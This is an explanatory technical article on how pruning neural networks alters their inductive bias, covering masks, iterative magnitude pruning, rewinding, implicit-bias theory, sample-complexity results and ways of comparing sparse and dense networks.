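# The Inductive Bias of Pruned Neural Networks

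## Pruning and inductive bias explained

Pruning means removing weights from a neural network. Weights are the numbers a network learns during training, and together with the network's wiring they determine its output for any input. Engineers prune to save memory, energy and computing time. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) notes that existing techniques could remove more than 90% of the weights without harming accuracy. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021), a survey of more than 300 papers, estimates that models can be made 10 to 100 times smaller.

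Accuracy here means the share of correct answers on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data, so it does not measure how a network handles other kinds of input. A pruned network and its dense parent (the unpruned network it came from) may have the same accuracy but different inductive biases, which can lead them to give different answers on unusual inputs.

### Inductive bias

The standard definition comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. In 1980 he used "bias" for any basis for choosing one generalization over another, apart from consistency with the training examples. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, illustrate it with toy blocks. A learner has to work out which blocks stay put on a table, and it sees two of them: a small blue cube, which is stable, and a small red sphere, which rolls off. One rule that fits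 is that blue blocks are stable and red ones are not. Another is that cubes are stable and spheres are not. Now a small blue sphere arrives. The colour rule predicts that it will stay, the shape rule that it will roll away, and nothing in the two training examples decides between them. Whatever does decide is the learner's inductive bias. (The term has nothing to do with prejudice against social groups, or with the additive constant in an artificial neuron that engineers also call a bias.)

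More data rules out more generalizations but never leaves only one. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) recounts Mitchell's argument that consistency with the examples is never enough to choose among those that remain, and that without generalizing beyond its examples, a learner cannot predict anything new. So every useful learner has a bias, and whether that bias helps depends on the problem. Gordon and desJardins cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learner beats another when performance is averaged uniformly over all possible problems. A pruned network whose bias differs from its parent's is therefore not necessarily worse, and could be better on some inputs and worse on others.

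A learner may prefer colour to shape for more than one reason. If it cannot perceive shape, it cannot use the shape rule. Gordon and desJardins call this a representational bias, and removing features from the learner's vocabulary strengthens it. If the learner perceives both properties but tries colour first, it has a procedural bias. *How to Shift Bias* similarly distinguishes exclusive biases, which rule concepts out, from preferential ones, which enough contrary evidence can overturn.

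Pruning permanently removes connections, which reduces the set of functions a network can represent and changes how training searches the functions that are left. The first effect can be weak. In Frankle and Carbin's experiments on a small network for handwritten digits, networks with a twentieth of the original weights still fitted the training set perfectly. The remaining connections could represent at least one function that fitted all the training data, and very probably many, so something other than capacity had to determine which one training found.

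### Where a network's preferences come from

*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) traces inductive bias to the architecture, the training algorithm and the handling of the training data. Initialization, the random weights from which training starts, is another source.

Architecture is the easiest to see. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, has units that each look at a small patch of the picture and reuse the same weights at every position. This builds in a preference for local patterns and for treating a pattern alike wherever it appears. Hoefler and colleagues point out that a convolution is a fully connected layer with most of its links removed. Take a 32-by-32 grey image feeding a layer of the same size. Full connection needs 1,024 × 1,024 weights, a little over a million. If each unit sees only a 3-by-3 patch, at most 9,216 remain, under 1% of the total,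 and sharing one filter across all positions brings the number down to nine. A designer, in other words, has pruned more than 99% of the links by hand before training starts, and the resulting pattern of gaps is a large part of why such networks suit images. (Magnitude pruning of a fully connected network can leave similar local patterns, as *Sifting out the features by pruning* (2021) reports.)

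Most architectural biases are harder to infer from a network's design. *Meta-Learning the Inductive Biases of Simple Neural Circuits* (2022) describes two simple networks that differ in depth and generalize differently from the same three training points, for no obvious reason.

The training algorithm contributes the best-studied preference, a tendency to fit low frequencies before high ones. "Frequency" here means how rapidly the network's output changes as its input moves, not how fine the texture in an image is. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a network with six layers of 256 units to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50, from 200 evenly spaced points. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the fastest wave had ten times the amplitude of the slowest and was therefore the biggest source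 of error.

In a companion experiment, they nudged the trained weights in random directions and found that the high-frequency parts of the function were much more fragile than the low-frequency parts. Pruning also disturbs trained weights, though not in a random direction, so it is reasonable to guess that it damages the high-frequency parts first. The experiment did not test this.

Spectral bias appears in modern image classifiers as well as in toy problems. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) measured it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled photographs. Changes that raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to give functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies close to the examples of each class, which complicates the idea that smoother functions are better. A mathematical description of training called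 the neural tangent kernel helps explain spectral bias, but *Spectral methods* (2026) notes that this explanation covers only some architectures and situations.

Initialization matters because gradient descent, the usual training procedure, moves the weights in small steps from their starting values. When Frankle and Carbin gave pruned networks new random starting weights but kept their connections, the networks learned more slowly and lost accuracy. Finally, engineers can deliberately introduce a preference through the data. For example, adding mirrored copies of every photograph pushes a network towards rules that ignore left and right.

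### Masks and the choice of weights

A network's weights form one long list *W*. A mask *m* is a list of the same length containing only zeros and ones, and multiplying the two entry by entry gives the pruned network, *W* ⊙ *m*. If the weights are (0.8, −0.05, 0.3, −1.2, 0.02) and the mask is (1, 0, 1, 1, 0), the pruned weights are (0.8, 0, 0.3, −1.2, 0). Sparsity is the fraction of weights removed, here 40%. Frankle and Carbin instead use the word for the fraction that remains, so their 25% sparsity is 75% in the more common usage.

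The mask in this example comes from magnitude pruning, which removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. The method is crude, but Hoefler and colleagues count it among the most effective. Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020), in *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, ranked weights across the whole network, whereas Frankle and Carbin, in their digit network, ranked them within each layer. A global ranking can remove nearly all the weights in one layer and almost none in another, so two masks of equal sparsity may describe quite different architectures.

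Unstructured pruning removes individual weights wherever they are in the network. Structured pruning removes them in groups, such as a neuron with all its connections or a whole convolutional filter. This leaves a smaller dense network, which runs faster on ordinary hardware. Unstructured pruning saves less in practice because the computer has to keep track of where the remaining weights are, but *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) notes that it can preserve accuracy even at high sparsity.

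Whether pruning is structured or unstructured affects inductive bias as well as speed. Structured pruning gives a narrower version of a familiar architecture, while unstructured pruning can produce a pattern of connections that nobody would have designed. Hoefler and colleagues describe experiments by Liu and others in which small structured networks trained from new random weights did as well as pruned ones. With unstructured masks on ImageNet, however, pruning followed by fine-tuning did better than training from scratch.

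### Retraining and rewinding

Removing weights usually lowers accuracy at first, so engineers retrain the remaining ones. Renda and colleagues compared three ways to do this. Suppose the original training took 90 epochs (passes through the data) and retraining will take 60. Fine-tuning continues from the weights at epoch 90 with the small step size used at the end of training. Weight rewinding resets the remaining weights to their values at epoch 30 and repeats the original schedule of step sizes from there. Learning-rate rewinding keeps the final weights but repeats the same schedule from epoch 30, so it starts with larger steps than fine-tuning does.

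Both kinds of rewinding beat fine-tuning on accuracy. After repeated rounds of pruning and learning-rate rewinding, ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, matched its original accuracy with about 17% of its weights. The starting point for retraining may also affect inductive bias. Fine-tuning takes small steps from the parent's solution, so one would expect the result to resemble the parent. Weight rewinding repeats much of the training with fewer connections, and it may reach a different solution.

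One-shot pruning removes all the chosen weights in a single step. Iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) spreads the removal over many rounds and rewinds after each. In the version that Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, set out, it runs as follows:

1. Create a dense network with random weights, and a mask of all ones.
2. Train it for a small number of steps, *k*, and save the weights at that point.
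3. Train the masked network from the saved weights to the end of the schedule.
4. Among the weights still present, find those with the smallest absolute values at the end of training and set their entries in the mask to zero.
5. Return the survivors to their saved values and go back to step 3, until the mask reaches the target sparsity.

Each round removes a fixed fraction of the remaining weights, so the number removed falls from round to round. At 30% a round, a network of one million weights loses 300,000 in the first round and about 12,100 in the tenth. After ten rounds, 0.7^10, or about 2.8%, of the weights remain, which is a sparsity of 97.2%. Frankle and colleagues remove 20% a round in their iterative runs, and at that rate it takes sixteen rounds to reach the same sparsity. The method takes a lot of computation because every round is a nearly complete training run.

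IMP returns a mask and a set of early weights. The resulting subnetwork is a winning ticket if, trained on its own, it matches the dense parent's accuracy. Frankle and Carbin originally reset the weights to initialization (*k* = 0). Later work rewound them to a point shortly after the start of training, because resetting to initialization failed on larger networks.

A winning ticket's mask comes from earlier training on the same data, even though the ticket itself is trained as a sparse network from the start. Step 4 selects weights by their size at the end of a run, so the mask carries information about the finished solution even after the weights are reset to their earlier values. Other methods train a sparse network without first training a dense one. *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (2026) calls these methods sparse-to-sparse,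 and calls training first and pruning afterwards dense-to-sparse. Some sparse-to-sparse methods fix the mask at random. SNIP, a method in Hoefler and colleagues' survey, scores each random initial weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss on one batch of data, then removes the weights with the lowest scores before training. Dynamic methods keep removing and regrowing connections during training. None of these methods produces a trained dense parent, so comparing their inductive biases with those of a dense network requires training one separately.

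### The extrapolation question and the retraining question

Two questions about pruned networks are easy to confuse. The extrapolation question is how a trained sparse network, with its weights fixed, behaves on inputs unlike those it was trained on. The retraining question is which solution training reaches when it restarts with the same mask from rewound or fresh weights, perhaps on new data.

A pruned network that keeps its inherited weights can behave differently from the same mask trained again. Suppose a dense network has learned to classify blocks by shape, and an engineer prunes it, keeps some connections from both shape and colour, and fine-tunes it. The network may still classify by shape because it inherited weights that use shape. If the engineer instead trains the same mask from new random weights, the network may well learn to use colour. The reverse can also happen, when pruning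 without retraining destroys the network's use of shape but training the mask again restores it. If the mask removes every connection from the shape inputs, the network can't relearn the shape rule from any amount of data.

*The Graphon Limit Hypothesis* (2025) gives a reason to expect the answer to the retraining question to depend on the pruning method. It presents evidence that, as networks widen, each method's masks approach a characteristic connection pattern, and that these patterns help explain why some sparse networks train faster than others. However, a difference in training speed doesn't necessarily mean a difference in the solution reached, so this dependence still needs to be tested.

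With a parent that prefers shape to colour, the terms retained, lost and shifted come out like this:

| | Extrapolation: the trained sparse network | Retraining: the masked architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Retained | Judges unfamiliar blocks by shape, as the parent does | Settles on shape again, about as readily as the dense architecture |
| Lost | Shows no remaining preference for shape | Settles on shape no more readily than on colour |
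| Shifted | Judges by colour instead, or relies on shape more or less heavily than the parent | Settles on colour, or needs more or less contrary evidence before it gives up shape |

The strength of a bias can be measured by how much contrary evidence it takes to overcome it. *Technical Note*, a paper on bias and the stability of learners, builds on Schaffer's (1992) proposal that a learner strongly biased towards one rule will adopt a rival only when the rival fits the data substantially better. An experimenter can start with training sets that support shape and colour equally and see which one the learner picks. If it picks shape, she can then tilt the data towards colour until it switches. If the masked architecture switches earlier than the dense one, its preference for shape has weakened but not disappeared.

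Two networks with equal test accuracy may have learned different rules, and may give different answers on the test set. Renda and colleagues use the standard definition of accuracy, which is performance on unseen data from the same distribution as the training set. If every test block is a blue cube or a red sphere, a rule based on colour and a rule based on shape both score 100%. If shape determines the correct label and one block in fifty breaks the pattern, the colour rule still scores 98%, a gap easily mistaken for noise between training runs. Two networks that are each right 95% of the time can disagree on up to 10% of test inputs if they never make mistakes on the same ones.

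Accuracy is even further from measuring what a mask would learn if the network were retrained from a fresh start. A fine-tuned network never restarts, so its accuracy carries no information about this. A winning ticket is retrained, but its accuracy shows only that the mask and its early weights can reach a good solution, and both block rules were good solutions by that standard.

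## Theory of how removing weights changes what training prefers

### A model with two weights

Pruning can change a prediction even in a model with two weights and one training example. The model predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and the example is *x* = (2, 1) with target 1. Any weights with 2*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1 fit it perfectly. Gradient descent from zero ends at (0.4, 0.2), because every step adds a multiple of the input to the weights, which keeps them in the ratio 2 to 1. This is also the solution with the smallest L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) states that gradient descent for linear regression generally finds the solution with the smallest L2 norm among all those with zero training error. Researchers call this preference an implicit bias because it isn't part of the training objective.

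Magnitude pruning removes the second weight. With the remaining weight of 0.4, the model predicts 0.8 on the training example, and retraining raises the weight to 0.5. The result, (0.5, 0), has an L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) of 0.5, the smallest of any solution, compared with 0.6 for the dense weights. Both models fit the training example, but on the new input (2, −1) the dense model predicts 0.6 and the pruned one predicts 1.0. With one weight left there is only one solution, so retraining from the inherited weight or a fresh one gives the same result here.

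Whether 1.0 is an improvement depends on the true target, which the training example does not determine. If the target is half of the first feature, the right answer is 1 and pruning has corrected an error. If the target is the second feature, the right answer is −1 and pruning has made the error worse.

The scale of the features determined which weight magnitude pruning removed. Suppose someone records the second feature in units a tenth the size, so that the example becomes (2, 10). Gradient descent now ends at about (0.019, 0.096), magnitude pruning removes the first weight, and retraining gives (0, 0.1). The new input becomes (2, −10), and the pruned model predicts −1 instead of 1. Only the units changed, but magnitude pruning kept the feature with the larger values, whether or not that feature causes the target.

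Pruning and retraining does not always find the minimum-L1 solution. Take two examples with three features: (1, 1, 2) with target 13, and (1, 2, 1) with target 20. Gradient descent from zero gives the weights (3, 8, 1), whose L1 norm is 12. Removing the smallest weight and retraining gives (6, 7, 0), which raises the L1 norm to 13. The minimum-L1 solution is (0, 9, 2), which drops the first feature and keeps the third. So a preference for few weights, a preference for a small L1 norm and the preference that magnitude pruning introduces can all differ.

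### From an L2-like to an L1-like preference

Training can also acquire an L1-like preference without any pruning. Suppose each weight is a product of two trainable numbers, *w* = *u*·*v*. The model can represent the same functions as before, but gradient descent moves through them differently. Write *g* for the gradient of the loss with respect to *w*, and let the training steps be infinitely small, an idealization called gradient flow. Then *u* changes at the rate −*v*·*g* and *v* at the rate −*u*·*g*, so the product changes at the rate

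d*w*/d*t* = −(*u*² + *v*²)·*g*.

The quantity *c* = *u*² − *v*² stays constant during training, because both squares change at the same rate. Since (*u*² + *v*²)² = (*u*² − *v*²)² + 4*u*²*v*², the equation becomes

d*w*/d*t* = −√(*c*² + 4*w*²)·*g*.

When *c* is large compared with the weights, the square root is nearly constant and *w* behaves as in ordinary gradient descent. When *c* is tiny, the speed is close to 2|*w*|, so large weights move quickly and weights near zero hardly move. If one feature's weight grows larger than the others early in training, the gap therefore widens.

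Gradient flow with a speed that depends on position in this way is an example of mirror flow, and for linear regression the theory identifies where it ends. Starting from *w* = 0 (with *c* positive), it reaches the solution that minimizes the sum, over all the weights, of

*R*(*w*) = ½[*w*·arcsinh(2*w*/*c*) − ½√(*c*² + 4*w*²) + *c*/2].

For weights much smaller than *c*, *R* is close to *w*²/(2*c*), an L2 preference. As *c* shrinks towards zero, *R* becomes nearly proportional to |*w*|, an L1 preference. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues analysed this transition for a family of simple linear networks in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (2020). They showed that the scale of initialization moves training between a "kernel" regime, in which the model behaves like a linear one, and a "rich" regime with other preferences.

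The two-weight example illustrates the transition. If both weights start with *u* = α and *v* = 0, so that *w* = 0 and *c* = α², the equations have the exact solution *w*₁ = (α²/2)·sinh(4*s*) and *w*₂ = (α²/2)·sinh(2*s*), where *s* grows from zero until the model fits the training example.

| Starting size α | Final weights | Prediction on (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.400, 0.200) | 0.60 |
| 1 | (0.405, 0.189) | 0.62 |
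| 0.1 | (0.483, 0.035) | 0.93 |
| 0.01 | (0.498, 0.004) | 0.99 |

At the smallest starting size, the dense model extrapolates almost exactly as the pruned one did. Pruning it would move the prediction only from 0.99 to 1.00, whereas pruning the ordinary dense model moved it from 0.6 to 1.0. How far pruning shifts the bias therefore depends on the bias the dense model already had. If that bias was already L1-like, removing the small weights changes little.

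The shape of the initialization, the network's width and the stopping time also affect where a model falls between the kernel and rich regimes. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) shows that the balance between the factors matters as well as their size, and that a more lopsided start pushes training towards the kernel regime. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) reports that, in these simple networks, a width of *k* has the same effect as multiplying the initialization scale by √*k*. In classification, training keeps increasing the model's confidence after every example is correct. The same paper finds that if this training never stops, the model eventually reaches the rich preference from any starting scale, so the stopping time affects which preference a real classifier ends up with.

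Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) gives a similar result through a different mechanism. For a fixed product *w*, the penalty ½(*u*² + *v*²) is smallest when the two factors are equal in size, and it then equals |*w*|. An L2 penalty on the factors is therefore an L1 penalty on the weight. Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Weight Factorization*, extended this to *D* factors, where the penalty is proportional to |*w*|^(2/*D*) and favors sparsity even more strongly. They also proved that the factored and unfactored objectives have matching minima in any network. This preference is explicit because it comes from an added penalty, whereas the mirror-flow preference appears without one.

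In the product form, weights near zero move so slowly that they rarely change sign. Jacobs, Gadhikar and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperbolic Aware Minimization*, tried to keep the L1-like preference without this drawback. Their method alternates an ordinary training step with one that multiplies each weight by a factor depending on its gradient. In the limit of small steps, a weight's speed is proportional to 1 + *a*|*w*|, where the engineer chooses *a*. The speed never falls below that of ordinary gradient descent, so weights can cross zero. The paper proves that, for linear regression started from zero, the preference moves from L2 to L1 as *a* grows.

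They then tested the method on ResNet-50 with ImageNet. At 90% sparsity, it raised the accuracy of AC/DC, which alternates dense and sparse training phases, from 74.75% to 76.66%. The dense network improved less, from 76.72% to 77.51%. The results cover only accuracy, and they do not separate the effect of the L1-like preference from that of easier zero crossing, because the method changes both.

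### Solutions that a masked network can represent but not reach

Weight signs matter a great deal when a mask is retrained. In *Sign-In to the Lottery*, Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) took the final masks from three methods of training a 90% sparse ResNet-50 on ImageNet: AC/DC; RiGL, which removes and regrows connections during training; and STR, which learns a threshold below which weights become zero. They then retrained each mask from different starting weights.

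| Starting weights | AC/DC mask | RiGL mask | STR mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, for comparison | 74.68% | 73.75% | 73.65% |
| Learned signs, random magnitudes | 74.88% | 73.74% | 73.77% |
| Learned magnitudes, random signs | 70.94% | 72.40% | 68.35% |
| Random signs and magnitudes | 70.60% | 71.89% | 68.38% |

Starting from the learned signs recovered all the accuracy lost with a random start, while starting from the learned magnitudes recovered almost none of it. The signs settle early, and using those from the tenth epoch brought accuracy within one percentage point of the original method for AC/DC and RiGL, and within two for STR. With fully random starting weights, the learned masks did about as well as a random mask. Much of the information that dense training supplies is therefore in the signs of the surviving weights rather than in the mask, so retraining the same mask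 with and without the learned signs could well lead to different solutions.

A one-neuron network shows how this can happen. Its output is *a*·max(0, *w*·*z*), and the target is max(0, *z*), which the network can represent with, for example, *a* = *w* = 1. Gadhikar and colleagues start *a* and *w* at equal magnitude, and gradient flow keeps their magnitudes equal. If *w* starts negative, the neuron is active only on negative inputs, where the target is zero, so training shrinks its output. Both weights fall to zero together, and the gradient vanishes. If *a* starts negative and *w* positive, *a* has to pass through zero to reach the right sign, but *w* reaches zero at the same time, so training stops again. Training reaches the target only if both weights start positive.

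If the neuron also has inputs that are irrelevant to the target, the weight on the relevant input can pass through zero while the other weights are nonzero, so the neuron stays active. Training can then correct a negative *w* when *a* is positive, and an engineer can prune the extra connections afterward. If a mask removes them before training, the network can still represent the right solution, but gradient descent can't reach it. In Gordon and desJardins's terms, the mask leaves the representation adequate but changes the procedural bias.

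Writing both weights as products helps in a different case, when *a* starts negative and *w* starts positive, because *a* can then move faster than *w* and cross zero first. Gadhikar and colleagues prove that this succeeds with probability 1 − (½)^*n* for *n* training examples. They also prove that no smooth rewriting of the two weights can make the sparse neuron succeed when *w* starts negative. In their simulations, combining the product form with extra inputs solved all four cases.

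### Learning speeds and the kernel of a sparse network

In Woodworth and colleagues' kernel regime, a network's weights move so little that its output is close to a linear function of them. What the network learns then depends on the neural tangent kernel, a measure of how much a training step on one input changes the prediction on another. For inputs *x* and *x*′, it is

Θ(*x*, *x*′) = Σᵢ (∂*f*(*x*)/∂*w*ᵢ)·(∂*f*(*x*′)/∂*w*ᵢ),

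where the sum runs over all the weights. A mask deletes terms from this sum.

The kernel of the two-weight model is *x*₁*x*₁′ + *x*₂*x*₂′. After training on (2, 1) with target 1, the model's prediction on a new input is the kernel between that input and the training input, divided by the kernel of the training input with itself. For (2, −1), this gives 3/5, the dense model's prediction of 0.6. Pruning the second weight removes the second term from the kernel, which gives 4/4, the pruned model's prediction of 1.0.

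The kernel also determines which patterns a network learns first. If the training set also includes (2, −1), with its own target, the kernel separates the two targets into their average and their difference. The error in the average shrinks in proportion to e^(−8*t*), and the error in the difference in proportion to e^(−2*t*). The rates, 8 and 2, are the kernel's eigenvalues. Removing the second weight leaves the first rate at 8 but reduces the second to zero, so the pruned model learns the average just as fast but never learns the difference. In a large network, a mask might slow the learning of some patterns and not others, without preventing the network from learning any of them.

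*The Graphon Limit Hypothesis* extends this analysis to whole pruning methods. Each neuron is given a position between 0 and 1, and a graphon is a function that gives the probability of a connection between any two positions in neighbouring layers. The hypothesis is that as networks get wider, a method's masks approach one graphon per layer, fixed by the architecture, the method and the sparsity. This requires each method to keep a fixed fraction of the weights and the hidden layers to grow at comparable rates.

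Taking the hypothesis as given, and adding some technical conditions (no single connection may dominate a neuron's input, for instance), the paper derives the kernel of an infinitely wide sparse network. The kernel is a sum over layers, and the connection probabilities along the paths from each layer to the output control the size of that layer's contribution. Random pruning is the simplest case. Each connection survives with the same probability *c*, and the kernel of a network with *L* hidden layers is

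Θ = *c*^*L* · Θ_dense.

With three hidden layers and 90% sparsity, the pruned network learns every pattern a thousand times more slowly than the dense one at the same step size, but in the same order. Multiplying a kernel by a constant does not change the solution it gives when it fits the data exactly. In this limit, random pruning before training should therefore fully preserve the dense network's inductive bias if training runs long enough. If training stops after a fixed number of steps, the pruned network will have learned fewer of the slow patterns than the dense one.

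Other methods produce uneven graphons. The paper tested random pruning, SNIP, a second gradient-based score called GraSP, and SynFlow, which favours connections on strong paths through the network. It applied each to fully connected networks of 100 to 2,000 units per layer, with 100 trials per setting. As width increased, each method's masks approached a distinct pattern. SynFlow's was blocky, with connections concentrated on a subset of neurons. The paper measured convergence against the widest network in the experiment, so the shrinking distances are consistent with the hypothesis but do not establish a limit beyond that width.

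A second experiment, on handwritten digits, compared the kernels of pruned networks with how quickly the networks trained. As sparsity rose from 50% to 95%, the kernels for SNIP and SynFlow became more concentrated in a few fast patterns, and networks pruned by these methods reduced the training loss faster than randomly pruned ones over the first 200 steps. The experiment did not compare predictions on unfamiliar inputs, so it does not show whether the finished networks are also more strongly biased towards those patterns.

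### When pruning reduces the amount of data needed

The theorems that show a benefit from pruning concern targets that depend on only a few inputs. In *Why Lottery Ticket Wins?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied data generated by a sparse network with one hidden layer, the oracle. The network being trained, the learner, has the same number of neurons and a mask that includes every connection the oracle uses. They proved that the number of examples needed to recover the oracle's weights grows in proportion to the average number of surviving connections per neuron, whereas in earlier results it grew with the number of inputs. With 500 inputs and 20 surviving connections per neuron, this reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about 25, ignoring constants. Training also converges faster, and from a wider region around the solution.

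The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, a correct mask, and a starting point near the solution, which a special initialization method provides. Zhang and colleagues tested the mask assumption on synthetic data, using masks that contained 85% to 90% of the oracle's connections, and found that the benefits persisted. They also ran iterative magnitude pruning on data from an oracle that used 20 of 100 inputs per neuron. Test error fell as the pruning ratio increased to 80%, beyond which the learner had fewer connections than the oracle and the error rose.

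Vural and Erdogdu (2024), in *Pruning is Optimal for Learning Sparse Features in High-Dimensions*, analysed a method that has to find the mask as well. In the simplest version of their problem, the target is a polynomial of a single weighted sum of *d* Gaussian inputs, and only about *d*^α of the inputs have nonzero weight, with α between 0 and 1. (Here α measures the sparsity of the target and is unrelated to the starting size above.) Their algorithm works as follows:

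1. For each input, start the network from weights that point mostly in a common reference direction and slightly towards that input, and measure the size of the gradient.
2. Keep roughly the *d*^α inputs with the largest gradients, and prune the connections to all the others.
3. Give the surviving connections new random weights, and train the first layer with one large gradient step.
4. Train the second layer to the end.

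The algorithm needs on the order of *d*^(α*k*) examples, up to logarithmic factors. Here *k* is the information exponent, the order of the first nonzero term when the target polynomial is written in Hermite polynomials. A higher *k* means the target's signal is harder to detect in the first gradient step. Training that treats all input directions alike needs at least about *d*^(*k*/2) examples in the worst case. For 10,000 inputs of which 10 matter (α = ¼), and *k* = 2, this means roughly 100 examples with pruning and 10,000 without, ignoring constants.

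Pruning individual input connections gives the network an advantage by introducing a preference for the original coordinates. Ordinary random weights have no preferred direction, so a dense network in this setting does not favour a function of three inputs over a function of three mixtures of all the inputs. The preference is useful when the relevant signal lies along a few coordinates. Otherwise the advantage disappears; once α exceeds ½, the guarantee for the pruned network no longer matches the lower bound. For targets that depend on several weighted sums, Vural and Erdogdu prove a similar result with *d*^(2α) examples, but only under a further condition that makes the signal visible early.

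The lower bound also covers only algorithms that learn from noisy correlations between the labels and functions of the inputs, where an adversary may choose the noise. Vural and Erdogdu point out that it does not strictly apply to gradient descent, although researchers often use it as a benchmark. Neither theorem applies to the choice between a causal feature and a shortcut, because in both settings the few relevant inputs are by definition the right ones. When two sparse rules fit equally well, one needs experiments with planted shortcuts to see which survives.

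### Evidence that training uses much of the available network

If ordinary training strongly favored sparse solutions, a wider network would use the same number of weights and leave the rest unused. Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*, tested this by training networks at up to five widths. They repeatedly removed the smallest 2% of the weights in each layer, without retraining, until validation accuracy had dropped by 5%. They call the fraction of weights that remained the effective density.

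The number of weights that survived pruning grew with the width of the network. A fully connected network of standard width, trained on handwritten digits, kept 43.3% of its weights. If the working part had a constant size, a network five times as wide would have kept 6.0%. It kept 32.2%, or about 620,000 weights, which is more than the 592,400 in an unpruned network of twice the standard width. In a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, doubling the width left the density almost unchanged, at 54.4% compared with 53.1%. In a convolutional network trained with the Adam optimizer, widening reduced the density from 43.0% to 36.4%, whereas a working part of constant size would have reduced it to 11.0%.

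Schoots and colleagues considered three possible causes. The first was that weights that start small stay small, which would fix the density from the beginning. In the first layer of the convolutional network, the sets of smallest weights before and after training overlapped by about 59%, compared with 16% expected by chance. In the first layer of the widest fully connected network, the overlap was only 3.1%, so the explanation fails there. They also considered whether wider networks learn different functions or use more specialized units, but reached no firm conclusion on either.

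An L2-like preference would produce this kind of spreading, although the study did not test for one. If a linear model has ten identical copies of a feature, gradient descent from zero puts a tenth of the weight on each. Deleting half the copies then halves the prediction, even though one copy would be enough after retraining. The study's main limitation is that it did not retrain the pruned networks, so it measures how widely a trained network spreads its solution over its weights, not how small a network could learn the task. The networks were also small, none used weight decay, and magnitude pruning may miss a smaller working subnetwork that another method would find.

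Even so, the results are evidence that pruning does more than remove weights the trained network no longer uses. Moderate pruning may remove only those, but heavier pruning in these networks also removes weights that contribute to the output, and retraining has to adjust the remaining weights to compensate.

### Assumptions that fail for large trained models

Almost all the exact results require a model that is linear in its inputs, a single hidden layer, or a kernel that stays fixed. Large networks learn new features as they train, so their kernels change, and learning speeds calculated at initialization may not describe the later stages. *The Graphon Limit Hypothesis* states that its evidence covers only fully connected networks with masks chosen before training, so its derivation excludes masks from iterative magnitude pruning, which depend on the trained weights.

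Two recent papers close some of the gaps in this theory. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) analyzes finite steps instead of infinitely small ones, including the noisy steps of stochastic gradient descent, in linear networks with more than two layers. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the mirror-flow approach to nonlinear networks. Step size also matters in practice. In one experiment by Kolb and colleagues, a factorized network trained on digits with steps that were too small did not become sparse, yet it generalized as well as a 99.4% sparse network trained with larger steps.

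The problem of scale from the two-weight example gets worse with depth. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, doubling every weight coming into a neuron and halving every weight going out leaves all predictions the same. But it may change which connections magnitude pruning removes. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different inductive biases after pruning, and a theory based only on that function could not predict the difference.

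The sample-complexity theorems assume independent Gaussian inputs and a target that depends on only a few coordinates. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, and no small set of pixels determines whether the picture contains a dog. The inputs to a deeper layer might come closer to meeting these conditions, but training produces those inputs.

These results describe training that continues after the mask is in place. But engineers often prune a large language model in one shot and then use it without retraining. The surviving weights keep their values from dense training, and removing the others changes the function directly. At that stage, the two-weight model has weights (0.4, 0) and predicts 0.8 on both (2, 1) and (2, −1). It no longer fits its training example, so theorems about which fitting solution training reaches do not apply to it.

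## Tests for whether a sparse and a dense network share a bias

Researchers can work out by hand how pruning changes the predictions of a model with two weights. For a network with millions, they have to compare the sparse and dense networks' outputs on the same inputs, compare their internal activity, or retrain a network with the same mask and look at what it learns. Each test misses some differences, and the results are hard to interpret without a seed baseline, which is the value the same test gives for two dense networks trained identically except for the random seed.

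### Disagreement and divergence between outputs

Fractional disagreement is the share of inputs on which two classifiers give different top answers:

*D* = (number of inputs with different top answers) / *N*.

Measuring the disagreement rate *D* requires neither labels nor access to the weights. However, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, points out that the possible values of *D* depend on accuracy. If the error rates are *e*₁ and *e*₂, *D* must lie between |*e*₁ − *e*₂| and *e*₁ + *e*₂. Two models that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on anything from 0% to 20% of inputs. If pruning lowers one model's accuracy to 80%, the range becomes 10% to 30%. A disagreement of 10% is therefore the midpoint of the range for the first pair but the minimum for the second. The survey describes a version that rescales *D* so that the two limits become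 0 and 1.

Disagreement also ignores confidence. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities that the networks assign. If the dense network gives class *c* the probability *p*_c and the sparse network gives it *q*_c, the divergence for one input is

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ_c *p*_c · ln(*p*_c / *q*_c),

and researchers usually average it over the inputs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give two pairs of outputs that show why confidence matters. If one network assigns probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 to two classes and the other assigns 0.51 and 0.49, their top answers differ, but the divergence is only 0.0008. If one assigns 0.99 and 0.01 and the other 0.51 and 0.49, their top answers are the same, but the divergence is 0.62.

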